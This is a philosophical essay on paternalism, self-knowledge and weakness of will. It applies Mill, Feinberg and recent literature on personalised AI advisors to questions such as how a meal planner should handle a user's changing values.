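Most of these exceptions concern how well people judge, but the principle in the opening chapter of *On Liberty* does not depend on that. Society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but the adult's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Someone could accept this and still believe that most people manage their lives badly.

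Being the best judge of a decision is different from having the right to make it. Suppose a woman decides to marry a man who will make her miserable, as all her friends correctly predict. Her friends are better judges of the match than she is, but they have no right to stop the wedding. Conversely, a driver may know better than anyone how much he would enjoy driving 120 miles an hour through a village, but he has no right to do it.

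Mill didn't keep the claims entirely separate. In that opening chapter he declines to rely on any abstract right independent of utility, so his defence of liberty has to rest on its long-run effects. But some of those effects don't depend on good judgement. In the third chapter he argues that people develop their faculties by making choices, just as they develop muscles by using them. The *Principles* adds that running one's own affairs is a large part of a people's practical education. On this view, a mistaken decision that isn't fatal may still do some good to the person who made it.

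The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the right to decide a basis that doesn't depend on consequences. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he compares a person to a sovereign state. A country may have a bad government, and its neighbour may be sure it could do better, but that doesn't give the neighbour the right to take over. Feinberg thinks competent adults have a similar authority over their own lives. The comparison won't persuade readers who think states deserve sovereignty only because their citizens usually fare better that way. But it accurately describes how many people feel when someone overrules them for their own good. They feel that the other person had no right to do it, whether or not that person's judgment was correct.

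### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

Anyone who accepts the right-to-decide claim still has to say which choices are really the person's own. Mill says that if a man starts to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man has heard the warning, Mill would let him decide.

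Feinberg developed this thought into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. When someone's conduct endangers only themselves, a soft paternalist would interfere if the choice is substantially non-voluntary, or temporarily to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist would also override voluntary choices. Feinberg defended the soft version and rejected the hard one. He doubted that the soft version counts as paternalism, since it protects people from things they haven't chosen.

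On Feinberg's account, a choice is fully voluntary when a competent adult makes it knowing the relevant facts, free from coercion and manipulation, and without exhaustion, panic, drugs or severe pain distorting their judgement. Few real choices meet all these conditions, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary enough for the purpose. The standard rises as the harm becomes more likely, more serious or harder to undo. For example, nobody needs to examine the state of mind of a diner who reaches for the salt, but a patient who asks for help to die should have to meet a very high standard.

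In one of Feinberg's examples, a patient asks for a drug that his doctor believes will harm him. If he wrongly thinks the drug is harmless, the doctor may refuse, because the patient hasn't chosen the harm. If he wants the drug because it is harmful, someone should first check whether he is in his right mind. If he really understands the danger and thinks the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg sees no ground for the law to stop him.

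Almost every bad decision involves some false belief, so if any false belief made a choice non-voluntary, soft paternalism would justify nearly as much interference as hard paternalism. Feinberg replies that a foolish choice can still be voluntary. A smoker who knows the risks and prefers to smoke may be unwise, but he isn't ignorant. The case is harder when the smoker can recite the statistics but feels sure that they apply only to other people. Even then, the natural remedy for a false belief is to correct it, which the bridge official had no time to do.

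Evidence of error matters indirectly, because it may show that a particular person didn't know what they were choosing. It can't show that people lack the right to make a bad choice.

### Employees who bought the wrong insurance

In most decisions, an observer can't tell a mistake from an unusual preference. A man who spends half his pay on opera tickets may be reckless or simply love opera. *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2015) describes a case in which mistakes and preferences are easier to tell apart.

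*Choose to Lose* (2017) examines the health plan choices of 23,894 employees at a large American firm that offered a long menu of plans. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split medical bills between employee and insurer, including through the deductible, the amount an employee must pay for care each year before the insurance starts to contribute. The firm had priced the plans so that nearly every one with a lower deductible left employees worse off than an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible, however much care they needed.

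A made-up pair of plans shows how that is possible. One has a deductible of $1,000. The other has a deductible of $500 but costs $600 more in premiums. An employee who needs no care saves $600 by taking the first plan. One who needs a great deal of care still saves $100, because the lower deductible is worth at most $500. Economists say that the first plan dominates the second. Neither caution nor the expectation of illness is a reason to choose the second plan.

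Most of the employees chose dominated plans. The extra spending came to about 24% of the premiums on the plans they picked, and low earners were more likely to make the mistake. Bhargava and colleagues then ran experiments with hypothetical choices from much simpler menus, and people chose similarly, so the length of the menu was probably not the main problem. The researchers attributed the choices to a poor understanding of insurance. Most employees would have done better if the firm had enrolled everyone in the plan with the best expected value.

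Other employers also often offer a plan that costs employees more than another, however much care they need. *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) compared high-deductible and low-deductible plans across firms and estimated that the high-deductible plan dominated at roughly half of them. The expected saving was typically over $500 a year. These figures describe the plans employers offered, so they don't show how many employees chose the worse one.

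The insurance study is strong evidence against the claim that people are the best judges of their own decisions, but it is unusual in that the researchers could identify the mistake without knowing anything about an employee's health, family or fears. If the plans had covered different doctors, an employee might have chosen one that looked too expensive because it was the only one that included a surgeon they trusted, and the researchers would have had to ask the employee to find that out.

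### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Medical decisions made on a patient's behalf are the opposite kind of test, because the right choice depends entirely on what the patient wants. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors in most American states turn to a relative or someone the patient has named. The law requires this surrogate to make the decision the patient would have made.

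*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to patients, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not.

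Talking with the patient may help surrogates more than that suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies of surrogates for people with cognitive impairment, where the median agreement was 71%. In one study, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were noticeably more accurate. In another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a member of the research team.

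The 68% figure should also be compared with the accuracy of a stranger who knows only what most patients want, which can be much higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A smaller study of 200 pairs, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* but limited to strokes, gives an example. In one scenario, patients could receive a standard drug or join a randomised trial, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 74% of the time. Since 78.5% of the patients declined the trial, a stranger who guessed "no" for everyone would have been right more often than the surrogates.

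The three reviewers tested this idea on a larger scale in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), using a crude rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the reviewers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because those scenarios were easier. Several studies have found that doctors predict patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates do.

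These results support Mill's premise that people know their own case best, at least compared with the alternatives. Even close relatives often get the answer wrong, and professional training doesn't help. But Mill also expected general presumptions to be wrong in individual cases, and here a very general one did as well as the family.

Software may eventually predict patients' choices better than relatives do. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal to train a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict that patient's choices. They haven't finished testing such a model. Another team's early machine-learning prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, about the same as typical estimates for relatives.

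Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model is unnecessary if a patient's records contain evidence of what they would want, because the family and doctors can read it themselves, in context. If the records don't contain such evidence, the model will fall back on what other people want and present its prediction as if it were specific to the patient. This second objection is hard to answer, but the first is less convincing when the family and doctors would have to search twenty years of email for the evidence and decide by morning.

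All these studies treat the patient's own answer as correct, so they can't show whether patients know what is good for them. Together with the insurance study, they suggest that an outsider who is better at arithmetic than the person deciding may still have little idea what that person wants.

### Conly's case for overriding bad choices

The philosopher Sarah Conly, a hard paternalist in Feinberg's terms, thinks that evidence of bad choices justifies much more interference than Mill or Feinberg allowed. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people share errors of reasoning that education and warnings have failed to correct, and that governments should therefore sometimes take the bad option away, for example by banning cigarettes.

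Conly supports bans that stop people from choosing bad means to their own ends, as a smoker does when she hopes to see her grandchildren grow up. She doesn't want the state to tell people what to value. She sets four conditions for a ban: it must serve people's own long-term aims, it must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and no other measure may do the job more efficiently. America's prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s would presumably fail because its costs exceeded its benefits. A firm that deleted dominated health plans from its menu would easily meet all four conditions.

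She also challenges the claim that people have a right to make their own decisions. In her view, respecting people means treating them as they are, and they are not the capable reasoners that defenders of autonomy describe. A law that binds everyone, including the legislators who passed it, doesn't treat anybody as inferior. Most people already accept compulsory seat belts and prescription-only medicines without feeling insulted.

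That answers the complaint that paternalism is insulting, but Feinberg's objection was that people have authority over their own lives even when they reason badly. Conly has to hold that a large enough gain in well-being can outweigh this authority, and she does. Her view is plausible for cigarettes, which kill many people who say they would like to quit, but much less so for second helpings of pudding, where the harm is small and the pleasure may be exactly what the person wanted.

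### What an outsider would have to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman accept that people make mistakes but doubt that policymakers can correct them. Their book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) sets out how much a policymaker would need to know. Suppose a government wants to tax snacks because people care too little about their future health. It would need to know how much people would eat if they weren't so impatient, which nobody has observed. It would also need to know how impatient they are and how this varies from person to person.

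Many people also manage their own weaknesses, for example by never keeping biscuits in the house. The government would need to know how common these habits are, and whether people would drop them once the tax seemed to make them unnecessary. Errors can also cancel each other out. A man who is too impatient but has an exaggerated fear of sugar may eat about the right amount. If a campaign cures only the fear, he will be worse off.

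This is a good reason to distrust fine adjustments to the behaviour of millions of people. It has little bearing on the insurance case, where the employer only needs to know that its staff would like to keep their money. Rizzo and Whitman are also concerned with officials who make one rule for everybody. An adviser who sees one person's habits every day has more of the relevant knowledge, although the surrogate studies suggest that large gaps remain even after decades of marriage.

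The economist Robert Sugden has a more radical objection. Economists who want to correct people's mistakes often assume that each person has consistent underlying preferences, which psychological errors distort when they choose. Sugden calls the supposed holder of these preferences the inner rational agent, and he argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that psychology gives no reason to believe it exists.

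A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. A paternalist will want to know which she really prefers. Sugden asks what she would want if she had perfect attention, memory and self-control. She might still want whichever dessert she saw first, without having made any error of reasoning. In that case she has no hidden preference to discover. Sunstein judges defaults by what people would choose if they were adequately informed, and that test would give no answer for her.

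Sugden's argument undermines both the best-judge claim and the paternalist's case. If there is no fact about which dessert the customer prefers, she can't be the best judge of it. He proposes evaluating arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want when they want it, whether or not those wants are consistent over time. This is closer to the right-to-decide claim, although his reasoning is different.

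His objection works best for small matters of taste. The employees who bought dominated insurance plans would presumably have wanted the extra money however the firm had laid out the menu, and the man on Mill's bridge doesn't want to fall into the river, however the choice is described to him. People can also want something in the evening and regret it by morning, which raises separate questions about weakness of will.

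### Choices nobody can evaluate in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul identifies decisions in which the person choosing lacks the knowledge that Mill's argument relies on. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way. One example is tasting durian, a fruit. Someone who has never eaten it can read about it but can't know how it will taste to them. A few of these experiences also change what a person cares about, and Paul's main example is having a first child.

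On the usual account of rational choice, a person imagines each outcome, decides how good it would be for them, and weighs it by its probability. Paul argues that prospective parents can't decide how good parenthood would be for them, because they don't know what being a parent to their own child will be like. They also can't assume that their present values are the right ones to use. A woman who values her independence may have a child and find that she wouldn't give the child up for any amount of independence. If she stays childless, she may remain glad that she did.

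The couple could consult surveys, which can show how satisfied parents are on average. But Paul thinks that someone who let the average decide would be setting aside her own point of view on one of the most personal choices she will ever make. Mill's worry about general presumptions also applies, because an average is a poor guide to the individual who is asking. Paul suggests that the couple instead ask whether they want to find out what being parents is like and who they would become.

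In the 13-week study by Li and colleagues, most planned life events were not followed by large changes in the preferences linked to them. But preferences about treatment for serious illness may change more often than people expect, since a healthy person who refuses treatment for some future disability has never lived with it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences in unpredictable ways.

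In such cases the best-judge claim fails, but no one else is the best judge either. Parents know how their own children changed their lives, but not how a different child would change someone else's. The case for letting the couple decide then has to rest on the right-to-decide claim.

### Which claim holds for which decision

Both claims hold for some kinds of decision and not for others.

| Kind of decision | Example | Best-judge claim | Right-to-decide claim |
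|---|---|---|---|
| Matter of taste | Whether to put coriander in the soup | Holds | Holds |
| Means to a stated goal | Which health plan will cost least | Often fails | Holds |
| Factual belief | Whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat | Fails, except for facts about oneself | Covers acting on the belief, once the person has heard the evidence |
| Irreversible choice | Whether to be sterilised | Weak | Holds, with a stricter test of voluntariness |
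| Choice that affects others | What to cook for a guest with an allergy | Doesn't cover the other person's interests | Gives way to definite harm |

The claim that each person is the best judge of their own decisions is strongest for taste in food, because no one else can overrule a person about what they like. Even here, the claim covers only foods the person has tried. A child who refuses olives on sight is predicting that they will dislike them, and an adult who has never eaten durian can also only predict whether they will like it.

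When someone states a goal, an adviser can show that their choice serves it badly without questioning their values. But people rarely state their whole goal. An employee who asks for the cheapest plan may also want to keep her doctor, and wouldn't think to mention it until she lost him. An adviser who thinks she has made a mistake should therefore show her the calculation. If she understands it and still wants the more expensive plan, the right-to-decide claim protects her choice.

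On questions of fact, the best judge is the person with the best evidence. People usually have the best evidence about their own pain or hunger, but planning to eat a mushroom doesn't help someone identify it. Other people also don't have to agree with a decision just because someone has the right to make it. A friend who knows the mushroom is poisonous needn't pretend it is safe, and if there is no time to explain, Feinberg's test would let her knock it out of the eater's hand.

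Mill's presumption depends on people being able to learn from a mistake and stop, and irreversible choices remove that safeguard. Mill even argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. For less extreme cases, Feinberg's rising standard supports checks such as a second conversation or a waiting period. These checks are compatible with the right to decide only if they end, because a clinic that keeps finding reasons to wait has made the decision itself.

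Mill's distinction between definite damage and mere disapproval applies when a choice affects others. A cook who loves peanuts is the best judge of her own dinner, but she cannot judge her guest's allergy. If the guest only dislikes the idea of other people eating peanuts, the cook may keep eating them at home.

A request can belong to several of these kinds at once. The user with high blood pressure who asks for a week of salty noodle soups knows best how much she enjoys them, but her doctor knows more about what the salt will do. Whether the pleasure is worth the risk depends on both, and she should make that judgment if she has understood what the doctor told her.

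## When a user's request conflicts with their earlier values

In January, a user tells her meal planner that she has become a vegetarian and wants help to stay one. In June, she asks it for a roast chicken. She gave both instructions herself, so appealing to her judgment or her right to decide about her own dinners doesn't settle which one the planner should follow. She may have asked for help in January precisely because she expected to want chicken in June, so the later instruction doesn't necessarily replace the earlier one.

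### The Anchoring Problem

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. A personalised advisor can "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever values the user holds now, or "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user set out with. If it always chases the horizon, it will go along with every excuse, but if it always drops anchor, it will treat a sincere change of mind as a lapse.

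An advisor with fixed values avoids the problem but can't adapt when a user's values change. Lang imagines one that follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and argues for it as insistently on day one thousand as on day one. A user who came to doubt the theory would get only counter-arguments. Lang prefers personalised advisors because they can change along with their users, provided they can tell a change in values from a lapse.

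Lang's advisor would keep one model of the user as she is now and another of the person she wants to become. Lang would combine questionnaires and interviews, perhaps with records such as searches and purchases, because people can misdescribe themselves and records can be misread. When the user asks a question, the advisor would compare the two models and give the answer most likely to narrow the gap between them.

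In Lang's example, the user is staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish. If she wants to become a strict vegetarian, the advisor will probably suggest that she decline. If she only wants to be more thoughtful about what she eats, it might suggest that she accept.

The model of the person the user wants to become also has to include how she wants to get there. Lang points out that someone who hopes to lose 20 pounds may not want to lose them in a month by any means necessary. The model may also be vague or contradictory. A user might want to be both a strict vegetarian and a guest who eats whatever she is given.

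### Three explanations for a lapsed vegetarian

Lang then supposes that the user has gone back to eating meat, while the advisor's model of the person she wants to become still describes a vegetarian. The advisor refers to that model in its answer about the host's dish, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in it. She is denying that she has those aspirations, not asking the advisor to put her present wishes above them.

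Lang gives three possible explanations, which the table applies to the meal planner.

| Explanation | What she might say | Evidence for it | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models were wrong | "I never wanted to be a vegetarian" | The planner inferred the goal from bean recipes she cooked for a flatmate | Correct the models |
| She has changed | "I no longer think eating meat is wrong" | She can say what changed her mind, and her old view now feels foreign to her | Update the models |
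| She is giving in to temptation or misreads herself | Either of the above | She feels she has betrayed her principles, or asks for meat only when she is tired and hungry | Discuss the change before accepting it |

If users are truthful and know themselves well, an assistant can tell a faulty model from a real change by whether they say "never" or "no longer". A lapse is the hardest to detect because a user who is giving in to temptation may say the same things and believe them. A user who wants the chicken has a motive to find a principle that permits it.

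Lang describes the same shift in someone who set out to live as a utilitarian. The person goes from thinking "I find this theory intolerably hard to live by" to thinking "this theory asks too much". They may have sincerely revised their values, and Giubilini and Savulescu imagined a user who moves to a milder view in this way. But living up to one's values often requires sacrifices that feel intolerable at the time, so the feeling is weak evidence that the values were mistaken.

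A user's words may not be enough to tell a real change in her values from a lapse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner starts with a 20% probability that its models are wrong, 30% that her values have changed and 50% that she is lapsing. She then says that she no longer believes in vegetarianism. If users say this 10% of the time when the models are wrong, 80% when their values have changed and 60% when they are lapsing, the probability that the models are wrong falls to 4%. The probability of a real change is now 43% and that of a lapse is 54%, so the planner still can't tell which it is.

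The assistant could learn more from the timing of her requests. Suppose she asks for meat again just after breakfast on Sunday, while planning the week ahead. If 80% of people would do this when they have changed or the models are wrong, but only 20% when they are lapsing, the probability of a real change rises to 72% and that of a lapse drops to 22%.

Guilt is a less reliable sign of wrongdoing than it seems. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong and feeling guilty about it. His guilt came from values he would have done well to give up. Similarly, a user who feels bad about eating chicken may have betrayed a principle she still holds, or may be abandoning one she has good reason to drop.

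### Weakness of will

Philosophers call acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement weakness of will, or akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) traces doubts about its possibility back to Plato's Socrates, who said nobody continues on one course while believing a better one is open to them.

The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates, holding that anyone who sincerely judges "I ought to decline the chicken" is also telling themselves to decline it, and that sincerely accepting such a command means obeying it if one can. A vegetarian who eats the chicken therefore either couldn't resist or didn't sincerely make the judgement. She may only have meant that other people would say she ought to decline. If Hare were right, an assistant could learn a user's values by watching what she ate, except when she acted under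 compulsion.

Hare's view is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the example of a man at a college dinner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. The man gives in to temptation quite calmly, without snatching at the ice cream or losing control of himself.

In 1970, Donald Davidson tried to explain how this can happen. He distinguished between judging that an act is better given all the reasons one has considered and judging outright that it is better. The man at the dinner judges that taking one portion is better given all the reasons he has considered, but he doesn't judge outright that it is better. In Davidson's view, a person's outright judgement matches what they most want to do.

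The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that the usual explanation, that people act on a reason they have already found to be weaker, requires counting that reason twice. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she gave the example of a dieter who eats a cookie. If the dieter has already weighed the cookie's taste against her health and decided that health matters more, she can't then use the taste again as her reason for eating it. Callard concludes that the dieter must be acting on a reason that her deliberation couldn't take into account.

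Callard calls this an intrinsic conflict. Lang contrasts it with the case of a visitor who has one day in a town and wants both to hike and to hear an orchestra. The visitor can't do both, but a love of hiking doesn't contradict a love of music. The vegetarian's two desires do conflict in themselves, because the taste of chicken is an excellent reason to eat it from one evaluative perspective, or way of seeing what matters, and no reason at all from the other. The dominant perspective is the one she endorses when she deliberates. When she lapses, she acts on a reason from the subordinate perspective.

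Lang would have the advisor support the dominant perspective by default but let the user challenge it. A subordinate perspective may be an old habit or the beginning of a new value. Callard uses "aspiration" for the work of acquiring a value one doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, a student might listen to classical music partly for a good grade, be embarrassed that grades matter to her, and hope to hear one day what music lovers hear. She has a reason to continue but can't yet state it fully.

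*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, finds this account more baffling than enlightening. The reviewer complains that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them, and would rather say that aspirants partly grasp a reason. A designer would probably find the reviewer's version easier to use, since a planner could ask a new vegetarian what she already enjoys about cooking without meat.

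Callard's theory is also hard to use in an assistant that is supposed to be neutral about values. She told Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring means learning what is really valuable. Whether a user's new enthusiasm for meat counts as aspiration would then depend partly on whether there is anything good about it, which a neutral assistant can't say. Lang accepts that an advisor can't be neutral about how values change, but he wants it to stay largely neutral about which values are right. He allows that designers could use a different theory.

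Lapses are even harder to detect under one such theory. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) describes Richard Holton's view that weakness of will is mainly a failure to act on one's intentions, and that changing an intention is weak only when one shouldn't have changed it. By the time the chicken arrives, a vegetarian may have persuaded herself that one dinner makes no difference. She then acts as she judges best at that moment, and feels no guilt that an assistant could notice. The only evidence of a lapse is her resolution in January and how easily she gave it up.

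### Exchanging reasons with the user

Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user exchange reasons before the advisor changes its models. The advisor can compare the user's behaviour over long periods, and the user knows how she feels and what has happened in her life. If either doubts what the other says, they should be able to explain why.

The advisor asks for more explanation when a change is abrupt, large and unexplained than when it is small and has a clear motive. If the user of the meal planner suddenly rejected vegetarianism, the planner might ask whether she ever believed in it, how she felt when it suggested declining the meat, and why her old view no longer seems right. It might also ask whether she has found a goal too demanding before and met it anyway, and what is different now.

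Suppose she answers that she has spent the spring working on a small farm and now objects only to factory farming. The planner could accept this and start suggesting meat from farms like that one. She only has to give the planner evidence that her view has changed, not prove that eating such meat is right. Lang admits that people explaining why they dropped an old view will easily end up defending the new one.

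On Callard's theory, the method can't settle intrinsic conflicts, because deliberation can't settle them, with or without an assistant. Lang accepts this and says the user must decide. But a user who has simply decided may have no further reason to give, so it may be pointless for an assistant to keep asking for one.

### Whether refusing to update amounts to a veto

Lang says that co-reasoning holds users to account without vetoing or coercing them. The advisor does this by "refusing revision or realignment without dialectical support", meaning it won't change its models until the user gives it good enough reasons.

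Whether this amounts to a veto depends on what the assistant controls. If it only gives advice, the user can hear that chicken doesn't fit her aspirations and eat it anyway. If it orders the groceries according to its models and refuses to change them, no chicken arrives. A designer could avoid this by separating the request from the models, so that the planner orders tonight's chicken without deciding whether her aspirations have changed. Its later suggestions would still reflect the old view, and she might get tired of hearing them every evening.

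The rule also favours whichever values the assistant recorded first. Lang says that when a user can't explain a change and other evidence is unclear, the advisor should keep its models as they are until it learns more. But the planner didn't ask the user to justify vegetarianism in January, when she may only have ticked a box. Lang mentions that there might be some reason to conserve existing perspectives, but he doesn't argue for it.

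This rule would probably favour articulate users. A barrister can make a craving sound like a considered change of view, while a nurse at the end of a shift who really has changed her mind may say only that she doesn't feel that way any more.

Suppose fluent users persuade the assistant 90% of the time when they have changed and 60% of the time when they are lapsing, while less fluent users persuade it 50% and 20% of the time. The gap is 30 percentage points in both groups, but the assistant wrongly rejects half of the less fluent users' real changes and only a tenth of the fluent users'. Lang leaves to further work how to design advisors for people with little self-insight or a limited capacity for long discussions, which may include most users of a meal planner on a weekday evening.

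Lang wants the assistant to explain its scepticism in a way that is faithful to how it works, but he notes that the reasons a language model gives can differ sharply from the process that produced its answer. He points to recent progress in research on the inner workings of these models. Until that research goes further, a user may have to answer objections that had little to do with the assistant's refusal, and so be held to a standard of honesty that the assistant can't meet.

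### Lang's replies to his critics

Lang considers whether a personalised advisor would help people with repugnant values, such as someone who sincerely wants to eliminate disability through forced sterilisation. He suggests that designers could exclude values far outside ordinary moral debate, much as companies already make chatbots refuse to help with murder. He puts more trust in the scrutiny of co-reasoning, which he expects bad values to survive less often than good ones. He offers no evidence for this, and a fanatic who spent months answering objections might get better at answering them and keep the same values.

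Another objection is that the advisor could change the values it is supposed to track. People often trust machines too much, so a user who is told that she is a vegetarian at heart may believe it and become one. Lang replies that all advice has some influence, and that advertisers and friends already affect what people value. He would let users choose how forcefully the advisor engages with them, with a restrained style as the default. This is sensible, though the advisor may influence users more than a friend would, because friends don't usually have years of records that seem to prove their opinions.

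Lang also doubts that an advisor based on a person's own values must exclude other people's. If a father wants to be more attentive, the advisor will probably send him back to his family, whose reactions may then change his values. A user who admires complete self-reliance might become more isolated, but Lang attributes this to the aspiration rather than the advisor.

He accepts that the advisor's answers have no moral authority of their own. The advisor would tell the vegetarian only what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be. If that person is wrong about animals, the advice is wrong too.

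The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects on political grounds in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that personalised advisors may help keep unjust arrangements in place by treating them as personal challenges. For example, a planner might coach a woman with two jobs on her willpower when her shifts are the real obstacle to cooking. Queloz wants protection from domination to come first, and wants the public to be able to contest the norms these advisors follow. He also thinks some civic burdens should not be personalised.

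Lang (2025) answers in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that his blueprint should rule out third-party interference if companies honour it. That is a lot to assume, because a company that earned money from meat brands, for example, would have an interest in treating every request for chicken as a real change of values.

### Advisors that track, inspire or ask

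iSAGE, the hypothetical advisor that Giubilini and colleagues designed for people whose moral views change, would report a change without asking the user to justify it. They imagine a woman called Alex who cares about family and loyalty but has started a job with long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE notices that her visits to her parents are getting further apart, and suggests video calls before her trips. It also tells her that over the past year career and success have gained ground on family among her values, so that she can consider whether she wants this.

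iSAGE would state how confident it was and which evidence it had used, and Alex could reject its conclusion. She would therefore avoid the burden of proof that Lang's advisor imposes. But a calendar records what she did, and her boss may have chosen the hours. An advisor that infers values from behaviour could easily mistake pressure or weakness for a change of heart. Giubilini and colleagues also worry about the opposite reaction, in which a committed environmentalist sees how far she has fallen short and gives up altogether.

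Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, are more concerned with the user's own moral abilities. They contrast a man who tells his friend that it is raining with one who points at the window. Both friends learn about the rain, but the second sees it for herself. Similarly, an authority machine tells the user "you should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak", while an inspiration machine asks her why she might choose the pizza.

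Landes and colleagues prefer inspiration to moral advice because someone who understands why an act is wrong can handle cases nobody has told them about. People who only follow moral advice may also lose the skill of judging for themselves, just as drivers who rely on navigation apps learn their way around more slowly. They therefore criticise advisors that work from values the user has entered, such as the one Giubilini and Savulescu proposed. A user of such an advisor may feel that her moral work is done once she has entered her values.

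An inspiration machine would give the lapsed vegetarian something to think about and leave the decision to her. Getting her to engage with it is difficult, because she will treat the machine's questions as orders if she trusts it too much and ignore them if she trusts it too little. Even a question like "Are you sure you want the steak?" implies that she shouldn't have it.

Landes and colleagues think the most promising design is the Socratic assistant, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It starts without a set of values and mainly asks users questions, such as what they mean by a word, whether a claim has any scientific basis, and whether two of their beliefs contradict each other. Giubilini and colleagues object that its emphasis on logical rigour may leave too little room for emotion in moral reasoning. The same objection applies to Lang's advisor, and it is another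 reason to expect fluent arguers to do well with both.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) gives an account of when a user's judgement remains their own after questioning. He thinks people aim for judgements that would stay the same if they considered a suitable range of further questions. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the central questions on a subject but doesn't try to convert them to the tutor's view. The tutor and the student may both think carefully and still disagree.

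Koralus also explains how a question can manipulate. In his example, a man in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same if he thought about it for longer. The delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today. Afraid of missing out, he orders that instead, for a reason he would reject on reflection. Koralus concludes that an assistant's questions can help the user seek the truth only if the assistant is seeking it too. He adds that nobody has to consider every possible question, so someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether there are better friends at another table.

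His test would work well for a vegetarian who wants chicken because she has confused two labels, since one question would clear that up. It works less well for an intrinsic conflict. She may reach a stable decision to decline the chicken if the assistant asks about animals, and an equally stable decision to accept it if the assistant asks about pleasure and hospitality. The assistant's choice of questions could then determine whether she eats the chicken, even though it never refused her anything.

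### Instructions that bind a later self

The conflict in June would be easier to resolve if the vegetarian had also told the planner in January, "If I ask for meat, remind me why I stopped, and make me wait until tomorrow." The planner would then be following her own instruction when it resisted her request. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. He told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release.

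A person can rationally want to keep to a plan when their mood changes. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, count resolve, the capacity to maintain one's intentions, among the capacities that make up practical rationality. A reminder supports that capacity, whereas a planner that refused to order meat would make it unnecessary.

The case of Ulysses is fairly easy, because the song would disturb his judgement only for a while, and afterwards he would be glad of the ropes. Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years, and he wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can't be revoked without his wife's consent. He makes her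 promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, but in middle age he does ask.

The older man has different values, which he may have thought about carefully, and he isn't under a spell. Parfit suggests that the man's wife might feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, as if he were a different person whom her middle-aged husband can't speak for. Other readers will think there is only one man, who is entitled to change his mind about his own land.

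The same dispute arises over advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they lose the capacity to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems thoroughly happy, and supposes that she once signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin would respect the directive because it expressed her view of her life as a whole when she could still form one. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that this sacrifices a contented patient to the opinions of someone who didn't know what her present life would be like.

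Another possibility is that authority belongs to whichever judgement takes more into account. Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) that a person can hold two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other. He uses this to explain weakness of will, but the idea is useful here because it doesn't favour the past or the present as such. After six months of vegetarian cooking and a spring on a farm, the user may know much more in June than she did in January, but she may consider much less of what she knows when it's nine in the evening and the fridge is empty.

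Lang limits how far users can bind their future selves. He notes that law and custom let people revise wills and advance directives, and he denies that users can coherently bind themselves to values that no longer matter to them. He also rules out submitting to a dictatorial assistant, for much the same reason that Mill ruled out selling oneself into slavery.

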